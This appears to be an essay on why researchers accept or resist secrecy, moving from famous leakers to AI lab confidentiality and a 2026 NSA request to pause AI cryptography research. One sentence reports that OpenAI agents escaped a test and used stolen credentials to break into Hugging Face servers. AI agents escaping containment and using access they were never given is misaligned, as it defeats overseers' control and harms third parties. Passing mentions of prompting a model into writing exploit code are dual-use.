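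The five objected to a war, to particular weapons, to surveillance or to the balance of power between countries. None of them seems to have acted because the government classified too many harmless documents. Secrecy was a large part of Vanunu's and Snowden's complaint, because it had kept the public from objecting. But a government could classify 90% fewer documents and still keep secret everything these two men revealed.

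### Motives in the wider record

Famous cases may be unusual, so a larger sample is useful. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the Defense Department, covers 209 Americans involved in espionage and related crimes between 1947 and 2015. Researchers used public sources to identify each person's only or strongest motive. Adding up the figures for the three periods in the study gives these totals:

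| Only or strongest motive | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 102 | 49% |
| Divided loyalties | 52 | 25% |
| Disgruntlement | 27 | 13% |
| Wish to please someone | 19 | 9% |
| Coercion | 5 | 2% |
| Thrills | 2 | 1% |
| Recognition | 2 | 1% |

Money was the strongest motive for 63% of those who began in the 1980s, but for 37% of those who began in 1990 or later. Divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause, rose from 18% to about 35%.

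Disgruntlement, which usually meant resentment about treatment at work, was the main motive for about one person in eight. It is the motive closest to Tom Tyler's idea that unfair treatment weakens people's sense of duty. But an employee who felt cheated of a promotion might have no complaint about secrecy.

The table can't rule out objections to secrecy as a motive, because it has no category for them. Someone who disclosed a document because they thought it should never have been secret would have been counted under another heading, perhaps divided loyalties or disgruntlement. The sources are also weak evidence of motive, and Herbig warns that spies tend to give flattering explanations of their actions after they are caught.

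Only seven of the 209 were leakers, who disclosed classified information to the press or other outsiders without working for a foreign government. (Snowden isn't in the sample because no court has tried him.) Their motives were mixed. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy because he was uneasy about Israeli lobbying and afraid that Israel would attack Iran. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, told investigators that a reporter had exploited his vanity. Both accounts involve policy or flattery much more than contempt for classification.

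Such people are also very rare. The sample includes 67 people who began spying after 1989, or fewer than three a year, while more than four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. Even if many spies were never caught, widespread cynicism about classification has not made espionage common.

### The leaks that officials tolerate

Leaks to the press are far more common than prosecutions for them. In a mid-1980s survey that Pozen cites, 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak information to the press. The question didn't mention classified information, but a Senate committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first six months of 1986.

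Most accounts describe leaking as a habit of senior officials. The officials in the survey commonly said that they leaked to correct false information, draw attention to an issue or build support for a policy. These look like ordinary political motives. Lower-level employees have fewer press contacts and less to gain from a story, and they could lose their careers.

Pozen argues that the government fails to punish most leaks partly because powerful people find them useful. Some disclosures are what he calls "plants", classified information that officials give reporters to promote a policy or test how people will react to it. Many others are "pleaks", which fall between a plant and a real leak because nobody is quite sure who authorized them. Leaving some real leaks unpunished makes plants harder to recognize, because if the government punished every real leak, foreign governments and the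 public could assume that any unpunished story was a plant.

On this account, overclassification can lead to disclosures without making anyone cynical. Officials can't explain a foreign policy to the public, or sometimes even to other parts of the government, if almost everything about it is secret. Tolerated leaks let officials get around the secrecy rules without formally changing them. Senior officials therefore treat classification as negotiable, although it still restrains junior employees.

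The political scientist Rahul Sagar doubts that officials choose to tolerate leaks as often as Pozen thinks. Experienced observers can often tell when officials planted a story by asking who benefits from it. He thinks the government fails to stop unauthorized leaks mainly because it can't. If prosecutors routinely forced American reporters to name their sources, leakers would go to foreign publishers, as Snowden did when he gave files to *The Guardian*. Lie detector tests are unreliable, and the press and civil liberties groups protest when the government cracks down.

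Sagar also thinks these protests work because so many Americans distrust government secrecy. If he is right, the theories of Tyler and Levi don't fully explain how consent matters. An agency may have the complete support of its staff and still struggle to punish an employee who discloses secrets, because voters and journalists don't accept its secrecy.

### Whether needless secrecy causes disclosures

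The 1956 Committee on Classified Information is one of the best sources for the claim that overclassification weakens respect for secrecy, but it blamed deliberate leaks mainly on rivalry among the Army, Navy and Air Force, which were competing for money and for control of new weapons. The committee had the strong impression that fairly senior people leaked information to help their own service. It admitted that it couldn't be certain, since investigators rarely identified the source of a leak. Officers with that motive might have leaked just as much under a perfectly run classification system.

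Technology is another explanation, especially for the size of recent disclosures. In an essay on the psychology of leaking, the CIA links changes in spying and leaking to the internet, mobile devices and greater computing power. Ellsberg had to photocopy 7,000 pages. In 2010 the Army private Chelsea Manning gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, which would have been almost impossible on paper. In Herbig's study, electronic files made up 3% of the media that the earliest group used to pass on information, and 28% of those used by the most recent group. One disaffected person can now disclose far more than before, so disclosures can grow even if the number of disaffected people does not.

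Timberwind, a classified Pentagon programme to build a nuclear-powered rocket, may fit the theory better. An unauthorized disclosure put it on the front page of *The New York Times* in April 1991. According to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), the government soon declassified the programme and then ended it. The government could hardly have believed that the programme's existence was still worth hiding. But its reaction is weak evidence of why someone disclosed the programme.

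A sudden reduction in secrecy should offer a better test. From 1993 to 1997 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the country's stock of weapons-grade plutonium and most of the secret research on laser fusion. If needless secrecy causes leaks, the department's remaining secrets should have leaked less often afterwards, compared with those of agencies that declassified much less. But such leaks are so rare that a fall from, say, four to two could easily be chance. The end of the Cold War had also changed how people felt about nuclear secrets.

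The reforms had another limit. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, points out in his newsletter, Secrecy News, that different groups wanted different information. Environmentalists wanted information about the environment, and arms controllers wanted figures on the stockpile. Some technical data interested nobody, and everyone agreed that other data should stay secret. Ten pages about contamination near a town could tempt a leaker much more than a million harmless pages that nobody wants to read.

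To test the link properly, researchers would need independent experts with clearances to judge a random sample of classified documents from each agency. They could then see whether agencies with more needless secrecy also had more leaks of information that deserved protection. They would also have to allow for other differences between agencies, such as the State Department's daily contact with reporters, which a weapons laboratory doesn't have.

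Defenders of secrecy can also reply that one person's conviction is a poor test of legitimacy. Even a group that accepts its rules can contain a dissenter, and a sincere leaker can be wrong about the harm or about what colleagues think.

A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees. In a given year, each employee who accepts its secrecy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disclosing a major secret, and each who doubts it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If 10% are doubters, the agency has about a 17% chance of at least one disclosure. If half are doubters, the chance is about 42%. A disclosure is therefore some evidence of wider discontent, but it could easily happen at an agency where nine people in ten accept the rules.

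Colleagues' actions before the disclosure are usually more informative. Other insiders had objected to the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did. William Binney, a senior mathematician, left the agency in 2001 and later said he did so because of its domestic surveillance. In 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department were ready to resign because they thought part of the surveillance programme was illegal, and President Bush agreed to change it. These officials had objected inside the government nine years before Snowden went to the press, which makes his disclosure much harder to dismiss as one man's eccentric opinion.

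## Company secrecy at AI laboratories compared with state classification

The companies that build the most powerful AI systems keep many of their methods secret, although the government doesn't classify most of this work. Most of their researchers accept this secrecy, even though they mostly come from a field that used to publish nearly everything. Whether they would also accept state classification depends on why they accept company secrecy.

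### From open papers to trade secrets

In the mid-2010s AI researchers could insist on publishing, because companies were competing to hire them. Apple, known for secrecy, began letting its AI researchers publish in late 2016, largely because the old policy made recruitment hard. OpenAI promised openness when it was founded in December 2015. But a few weeks later one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it was "totally OK to not share the science" once AI became more powerful. He thought sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime.

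In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had recreated GPT-2 and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he wanted researchers to get used to caution before someone built a more dangerous model. He had no contract with OpenAI and faced no penalty, so his consent was voluntary, like the fission physicists' in 1940. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

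OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing its work on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, under these rules. Another, who had left, called a ban on publishing a career killer. The company replied that its teams could still publish.

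Some people quit over the restrictions, but most stayed. Today even evidence about safety is partly secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this evidence could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

### Why most researchers go along with it

Money is an obvious reason for AI researchers to accept company secrecy. They often receive much of their pay in shares, so a secret that keeps their employer ahead also makes them richer, whereas a weapons physicist's salary never depended on secrecy in this way. In the earlier inequality, the benefit of staying inside is therefore very large, and giving a method to a rival would reduce it.

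Researchers also choose their contracts and can leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, though departing employees still can't take trade secrets with them. In Britain, Google DeepMind has kept some departing staff on paid leave for up to a year, according to Business Insider. But few universities can afford the computers needed to train the largest models, so researchers who want to work on them usually have to move to another secretive company, a problem similar to that of physicists who needed a reactor.

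Other researchers accept secrecy because they believe in the company's mission, or think that publishing would help criminals or speed up a dangerous race. These beliefs are hard to separate from commercial interest, because hiding a training method from competitors serves both. One way to tell them apart is to look at when the secrecy ends. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, then released it when the danger looked small. If a company kept a harmless but profitable method secret, commercial interest would be a better explanation than danger.

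### How the two kinds of secrecy differ

| | Company secrecy | American state classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of authority | A contract and trade secret law | Statutes and presidential orders |
| Who benefits | Owners and staff with shares, and the public if release would be dangerous | The public in principle, and sometimes officials who want to avoid embarrassment |
| Penalty | Dismissal, a lawsuit, or prison for stealing trade secrets | Loss of clearance and job, or prison, up to life in the worst cases |
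| Exit | A job at a rival or a university, without the secrets | Unclassified work, with a lifelong duty of silence |
| Appeal | Managers, the board, then a court or arbitrator | Internal panels, then courts that usually defer to the agency |
| End date | None fixed, but protection ends once the information is public | Often 10 to 25 years, but none for Restricted Data |
| Foreign staff | Usually eligible, within export rules | Rarely eligible |
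| Protection for reporting wrongdoing | Limited laws that cover reports to officials and some managers | Limited laws that cover reports to inspectors and Congress |

Trade secret law also lets a competitor use the same idea if they discover it independently, which the rules on Restricted Data do not.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign, though he risked losing about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

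OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Piper then published company documents with his signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from their promises. The agreement had evidently caused some of their earlier silence.

In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because these focus on illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.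 But they agreed that companies could protect their trade secrets, so they apparently did not object to secrecy about methods.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

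ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In an open letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

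Both sides could be partly right, since someone can share a document for good reasons and still break a rule. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three shared. But if the letter is accurate, Balesni accepted that some information should stay secret but disagreed with his employer about which information. The three also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). Their fear resembles the uncertainty a Senate committee found among cryptographers in 1978.

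### What outside evaluators may publish

The same problem affects evaluators the companies invite in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to its two unnamed sources, the companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. Proposals included having laboratory staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

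Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, though it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

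On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR evaluators access much like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced terms for four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

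METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how much a right to redact can matter. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers are better off than they were with the Senate's classified study of the Data Encryption Standard, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

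METR appears to use its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also what competitors would most like to know. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

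Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this kind of trust. Researchers have no settled method for measuring the risk, so they need to see the evidence to develop standards. This resembles Merton's argument for openness in science. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Any check that depends on a company's permission has this serious weakness, however honest the evaluators are.

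### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or certain colleagues with authority to investigate. The company can't punish them for it or forbid it by contract. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

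The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its list of recipients also leaves out the press and outside evaluators, so a researcher who took a concern straight to METR probably couldn't rely on the law.

Federal trade secret law gives everyone a narrower protection. An employee can reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This does little for someone worried about a danger that involves no such violation. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect AI employees nationwide when they report such dangers.

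### Whether acceptance would carry over to the state

AI researchers already work under many of the practices of state secrecy. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI limited sensitive projects to selected staff, who could discuss them in shared offices only with others on the project. The evaluator METR has six levels of confidentiality, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It gives information about unreleased models only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Scientists at Los Alamos fought to avoid this kind of compartmentalization.

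A government rule could be easier to accept in one respect. A researcher who withholds a dangerous result today may see a rival publish it, as Leahy did. If the rule bound every American laboratory, nobody would lose out to a domestic competitor by complying, a condition that Levi's account requires for contingent consent.

AI researchers have had some say in how their companies are run. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. They could make this threat because Microsoft wanted to hire them and would let them continue the same work. If a secrecy law covered every American laboratory, researchers could not avoid it by moving from one to another.

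State secrecy would also exclude many of the people who do the work, and some could lose their jobs even if they fully supported the secrecy. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A security clearance normally requires citizenship. Many researchers from abroad have since become citizens, but having relatives in another country can still make a clearance harder to get.

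Company secrets also don't have to last very long, because even a few months' lead can be worth a lot to a company. Suppose that 500 people know a training method, that 10% of them leave for rivals each year, and that each person who leaves has a 5% chance of passing it on. The method has about a 28% chance of staying secret for six months and an 8% chance for a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 and kept its detailed reasoning hidden. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. A government that wanted to keep a code-breaking technique from other countries for a decade would need the same 500 people to guard it much more closely.

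AI researchers would probably accept a narrow classification rule covering results they already consider dangerous, especially if foreign colleagues could keep working on everything else. They are much less likely to accept classification of AI methods in general. They now keep those methods secret in exchange for shares, a choice of employers and the prospect of the secrets soon getting out, and classification would offer them none of these.

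## Whether AI researchers would accept government secrecy

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked leading AI companies to stop some of their cryptography research, and most or all of them did. Their response is better evidence of how the AI field would react to state secrecy than its experience with company rules. But the episode is only a few months old, and much of what we know about it comes from anonymous sources. It is also stronger evidence of what companies will accept than of what their researchers think.

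### The pause and the public warning

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered mathematical weaknesses in encryption that internet users rely on while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had made the discoveries in recent months and promptly reported them to the government. They chose not to give exact dates.

According to VandeHei, the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said their progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than expected. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

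The NSA then asked AI companies to pause AI-powered cryptography research. In the fullest account, a Reuters report of December 6 republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's nearly stopped in November. It is less clear when OpenAI paused. VandeHei, writing in Axios the same day, was unsure whether every company had complied.

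The companies may have understood the request differently. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the NSA wanted any further research kept to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, so "pause" may not have meant a complete stop. Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to post-quantum encryption, on November 30, so its pause evidently didn't cover their release.

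On December 2, the NSA publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, and it urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the call that day (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026). The chief technical officer of Britain's cyber security agency called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat.

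In their joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses didn't affect the new post-quantum standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027.

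### The rules under consideration

Reuters's sources say the NSA is considering tighter rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. The agency would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would also have to limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

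The NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies, but Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA intends them as formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them. It is also unclear whether they would apply to only a few companies or to every university mathematician with an AI subscription.

The legal basis for secrecy is a difficulty because cryptography still has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government often requires clearances for work it pays for, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. It could try export controls or attach conditions to federal contracts, though either might be challenged in court.

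The government may not need a formal rule to secure secrecy from AI companies. VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to agree to a request for secrecy that it could legally refuse, much as software vendors in the 1990s avoided criticizing the officials who approved their exports.

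### Theft and independent discovery

Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the American companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A pause reduces this risk because the companies would develop no new attacks for China to steal during it, but it doesn't protect the weaknesses they have already found.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort is doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The history of cryptography mostly supports him. Diffie and Hellman worked out their method without secret information, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now independently found weaknesses within months of each other.

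Officials and Soghoian worry about different ways China could get a new attack, and how much a pause would help depends on how likely each one is. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose that without a pause, an American company would find an attack early in the next six months, and China would have a 15% chance of stealing it. If China also had a 60% chance of finding the attack by itself, its total chance of getting it would be 66%, and a pause would lower that only to 60%. But if China's chance of finding it were just 10%, a pause would cut the total from about 24% to 10%. The officials' case for a pause is therefore much stronger if American companies are far ahead.

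One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers are working on the same problems, a pause of that length could use up about two-thirds of the lead. This comparison is rough, because the lag in cryptography may differ from the lag in general ability. American companies could also keep improving their general models during the pause and return to cryptography with better ones.

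Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues differently in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that people who find a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully, and she welcomes closer coordination with national security agencies. But she distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Her argument is close to the traditional case for public ciphers, because cryptographers are less sure whether a system is safe if people stop trying to break it. She also has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

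Her point is more pressing now because governments are telling everyone to adopt new algorithms quickly, and flaws will be far easier to fix if researchers find them before the change. A pause that covered attacks on the new algorithms would delay this testing when it was most useful.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that early warning gives defenders time to act, and pointed out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. They did not criticize the NSA, but it would be unusual for companies that fully agreed with a pause to make these arguments in a public statement.

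### Company consent and researcher consent

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more deferential. In a podcast on December 6, he called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should determine how such work proceeds and who sees what. He also expected "a new level of closeness in partnership between the government and the companies", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*.

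Altman may well believe this, since a sudden failure of encryption would hurt OpenAI and its customers as well as everyone else. But OpenAI also has other business with the government, and cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, brings in little revenue by itself, so giving it up costs much less than giving up a profitable model. The NSA also seems to have asked OpenAI's main American competitors for the same thing, so a company that complied had less reason to fear falling behind them. Contingent consent requires this assurance, which would weaken if one of the companies were found to have continued the research.

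A company's agreement is weak evidence that its employees agree. Executives can order a pause, but a cryptographer who spent years learning to find weaknesses in algorithms loses more from it. Reuters's sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One complained that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just as attention turned to weaknesses in long-established algorithms.

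Foreign staff could lose the most. According to one source, some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work if it were classified. Barring them would protect very little, because they already know what they discovered. But it could stop them from building on the result at an American company, which would give them a good reason to continue the research in another country.

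Two anonymous sources can't show how common these complaints are, and unhappy people may be more likely to call a reporter. But employees have reasons to keep quiet in public, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how the story came out in about a week through The Information, *The New York Times*, Axios and Reuters. The reporters' sources disclosed the pauses and the proposed rules, but apparently not how any of the attacks work. Wartime physicists such as Szilard behaved similarly, fighting the government over policy but keeping its technical secrets. The sources may have been executives or officials rather than researchers, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

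### What cryptographers have said as a group

The closest thing to a collective response from cryptographers comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which appeared in late November. Its 21 members advise on how to disclose a break in encryption and warn the people it affects. They serve in a personal capacity, so the group doesn't speak for the profession or their employers.

Steve Weis, the engineer who once asked NIST for its records on the elliptic curve seeds, announced the group. He now works at Anthropic, which raised doubts about whether the group was Anthropic's. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis called it independent and "not an Anthropic group". The group's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

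The group had already shown how outside review might work. Anthropic gave several members its lattice results on November 16, two weeks before publication, so outsiders got an expert opinion along with the news. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needed vastly more computation than known attacks on the current post-quantum standards. The members advised people to keep moving to those standards, but expected that someone would soon improve the attack.

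CIRG's members urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. They didn't discuss clearances or the NSA's request, which was not yet public. But a rule that hid failed attacks as well as successful ones would deprive cryptographers of evidence that a system is secure. A clearance requirement would also probably exclude some members, since at least five of the 21 work at institutions outside the United States.

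Other experts could only guess. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Schneier (2026) wrote that he had no inside knowledge and was annoyed about it. He stressed that even a sensational research result may be far from breaking real traffic. Distinguishing between sensational results and practical attacks is useful for deciding what to restrict, but someone has to see a result to make that distinction.

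### The June order and the testing framework

The cryptography dispute followed two others about government control of AI. In June 2026 the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, amid concern about Chinese access to Mythos. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

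Amazon had found a way to get Fable to write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Both attackers and the people who fix flaws can use these programs. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work. Stamos feared that the government had set a precedent against defensive research with American models. Critics also thought the government was creating unwritten rules, which researchers can't reliably follow.

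The letter shows that a threat from China doesn't automatically persuade experts to accept a restriction. Its supporters also worried about foreign rivals, but they thought limiting American tools would help those rivals. The administration further damaged its case by describing a security researcher whom Anthropic had consulted as a "radical Democrat". This gave anyone who wanted a neutral decision about a technical risk a reason for distrust.

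The second dispute is about the government's unpublished framework for testing advanced models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that by mid-September the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes.

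A government can have good reasons to hide how an attack works and much weaker reasons to hide the standard it uses to judge one. Some test questions might help a company cheat or help a criminal, but officials could keep those secret and still publish who decides, what kinds of danger they consider and how to appeal. If they don't publish this information, researchers may assume that more is forbidden than actually is, as people did under Soviet censorship.

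### What surveys add

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that a strong majority wanted machine learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. The respondents put a lot of trust in scientific and international organizations to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries.

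These answers are consistent if researchers accept review by people they regard as peers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so researchers would probably not have been very willing to accept its review. But the survey predates the release of ChatGPT and models that can find weaknesses in encryption, so researchers might be warier of open publication today.

A Pew Research Center survey, conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, questioned 1,013 AI experts in the United States. About 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. An expert who distrusts both might still accept some government control as a check on companies. Neither survey asked about clearances or classification, so both give only indirect evidence of whether researchers would accept the NSA's proposals.

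### Scoring the case

The American and Soviet cases suggest six conditions that affect whether researchers accept secrecy. So far, the NSA's pause and proposed rules satisfy most of these conditions poorly.

| Condition | Situation in December 2026 | Support for consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believed threat | Companies and some leading experts accept caution about dangerous findings, but many doubt that research should stop | Mixed |
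| Trust | The NSA has the expertise, but also a record that includes Dual EC | Weak |
| A share in the rules | Companies have seen the proposals, but researchers have no known formal role | Weak |
| Narrow scope | Nobody outside knows exactly what counts as sensitive work | Weak |
| End date | None reported for the pause or the proposed rules | Weak |
| Outside options | Researchers can change jobs, but few other employers have models as strong | Mixed |

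The first row matters most for designing a rule. Researchers seem much more willing to believe that it would be dangerous to publish a working attack than that it is dangerous to look for one. Even Martin Hellman would object to simply publishing a fast way to factor large numbers.

Outside options are harder to assess. A cryptographer can still do mathematics at a university, as in the 1970s, but the strongest AI models belong to a few companies that have agreed to limit their use for such work. A professor who never consented to the restriction could find that a commercial model refuses to help test a cipher. The restriction is therefore harder to escape, but no more acceptable. The professor could also turn to a foreign model, which American officials would not want.

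On this evidence, most researchers would probably obey a broad clearance rule at first, and many would resent it. Some foreign cryptographers would leave or move to other subjects, and universities or companies might challenge the rule in court. Researchers could really agree to a narrower rule, partly because Goldwasser and the companies already accept careful disclosure.

### Rules that researchers might accept

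Such a rule would cover working attacks on widely used systems and the details needed to build them. It would leave researchers free to look for weaknesses, test post-quantum algorithms and report failed attacks. Companies would still have to guard dangerous results against theft, with far stricter security than they use for ordinary research. Officials who think no company can keep such a result safe would reject this compromise, and a successful theft would be strong evidence for their position.

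The secrecy should also have an end date, such as when the most important systems have moved to encryption that the attack doesn't affect. Officials could set a first deadline of six months and let an outside panel extend it if, for example, hospitals or banks needed longer. A few secrets might have to be kept after the changeover, because spies could still use the attack to read old encrypted messages they had stored. But the government would have to justify each extension, rather than researchers having to ask when they could publish.

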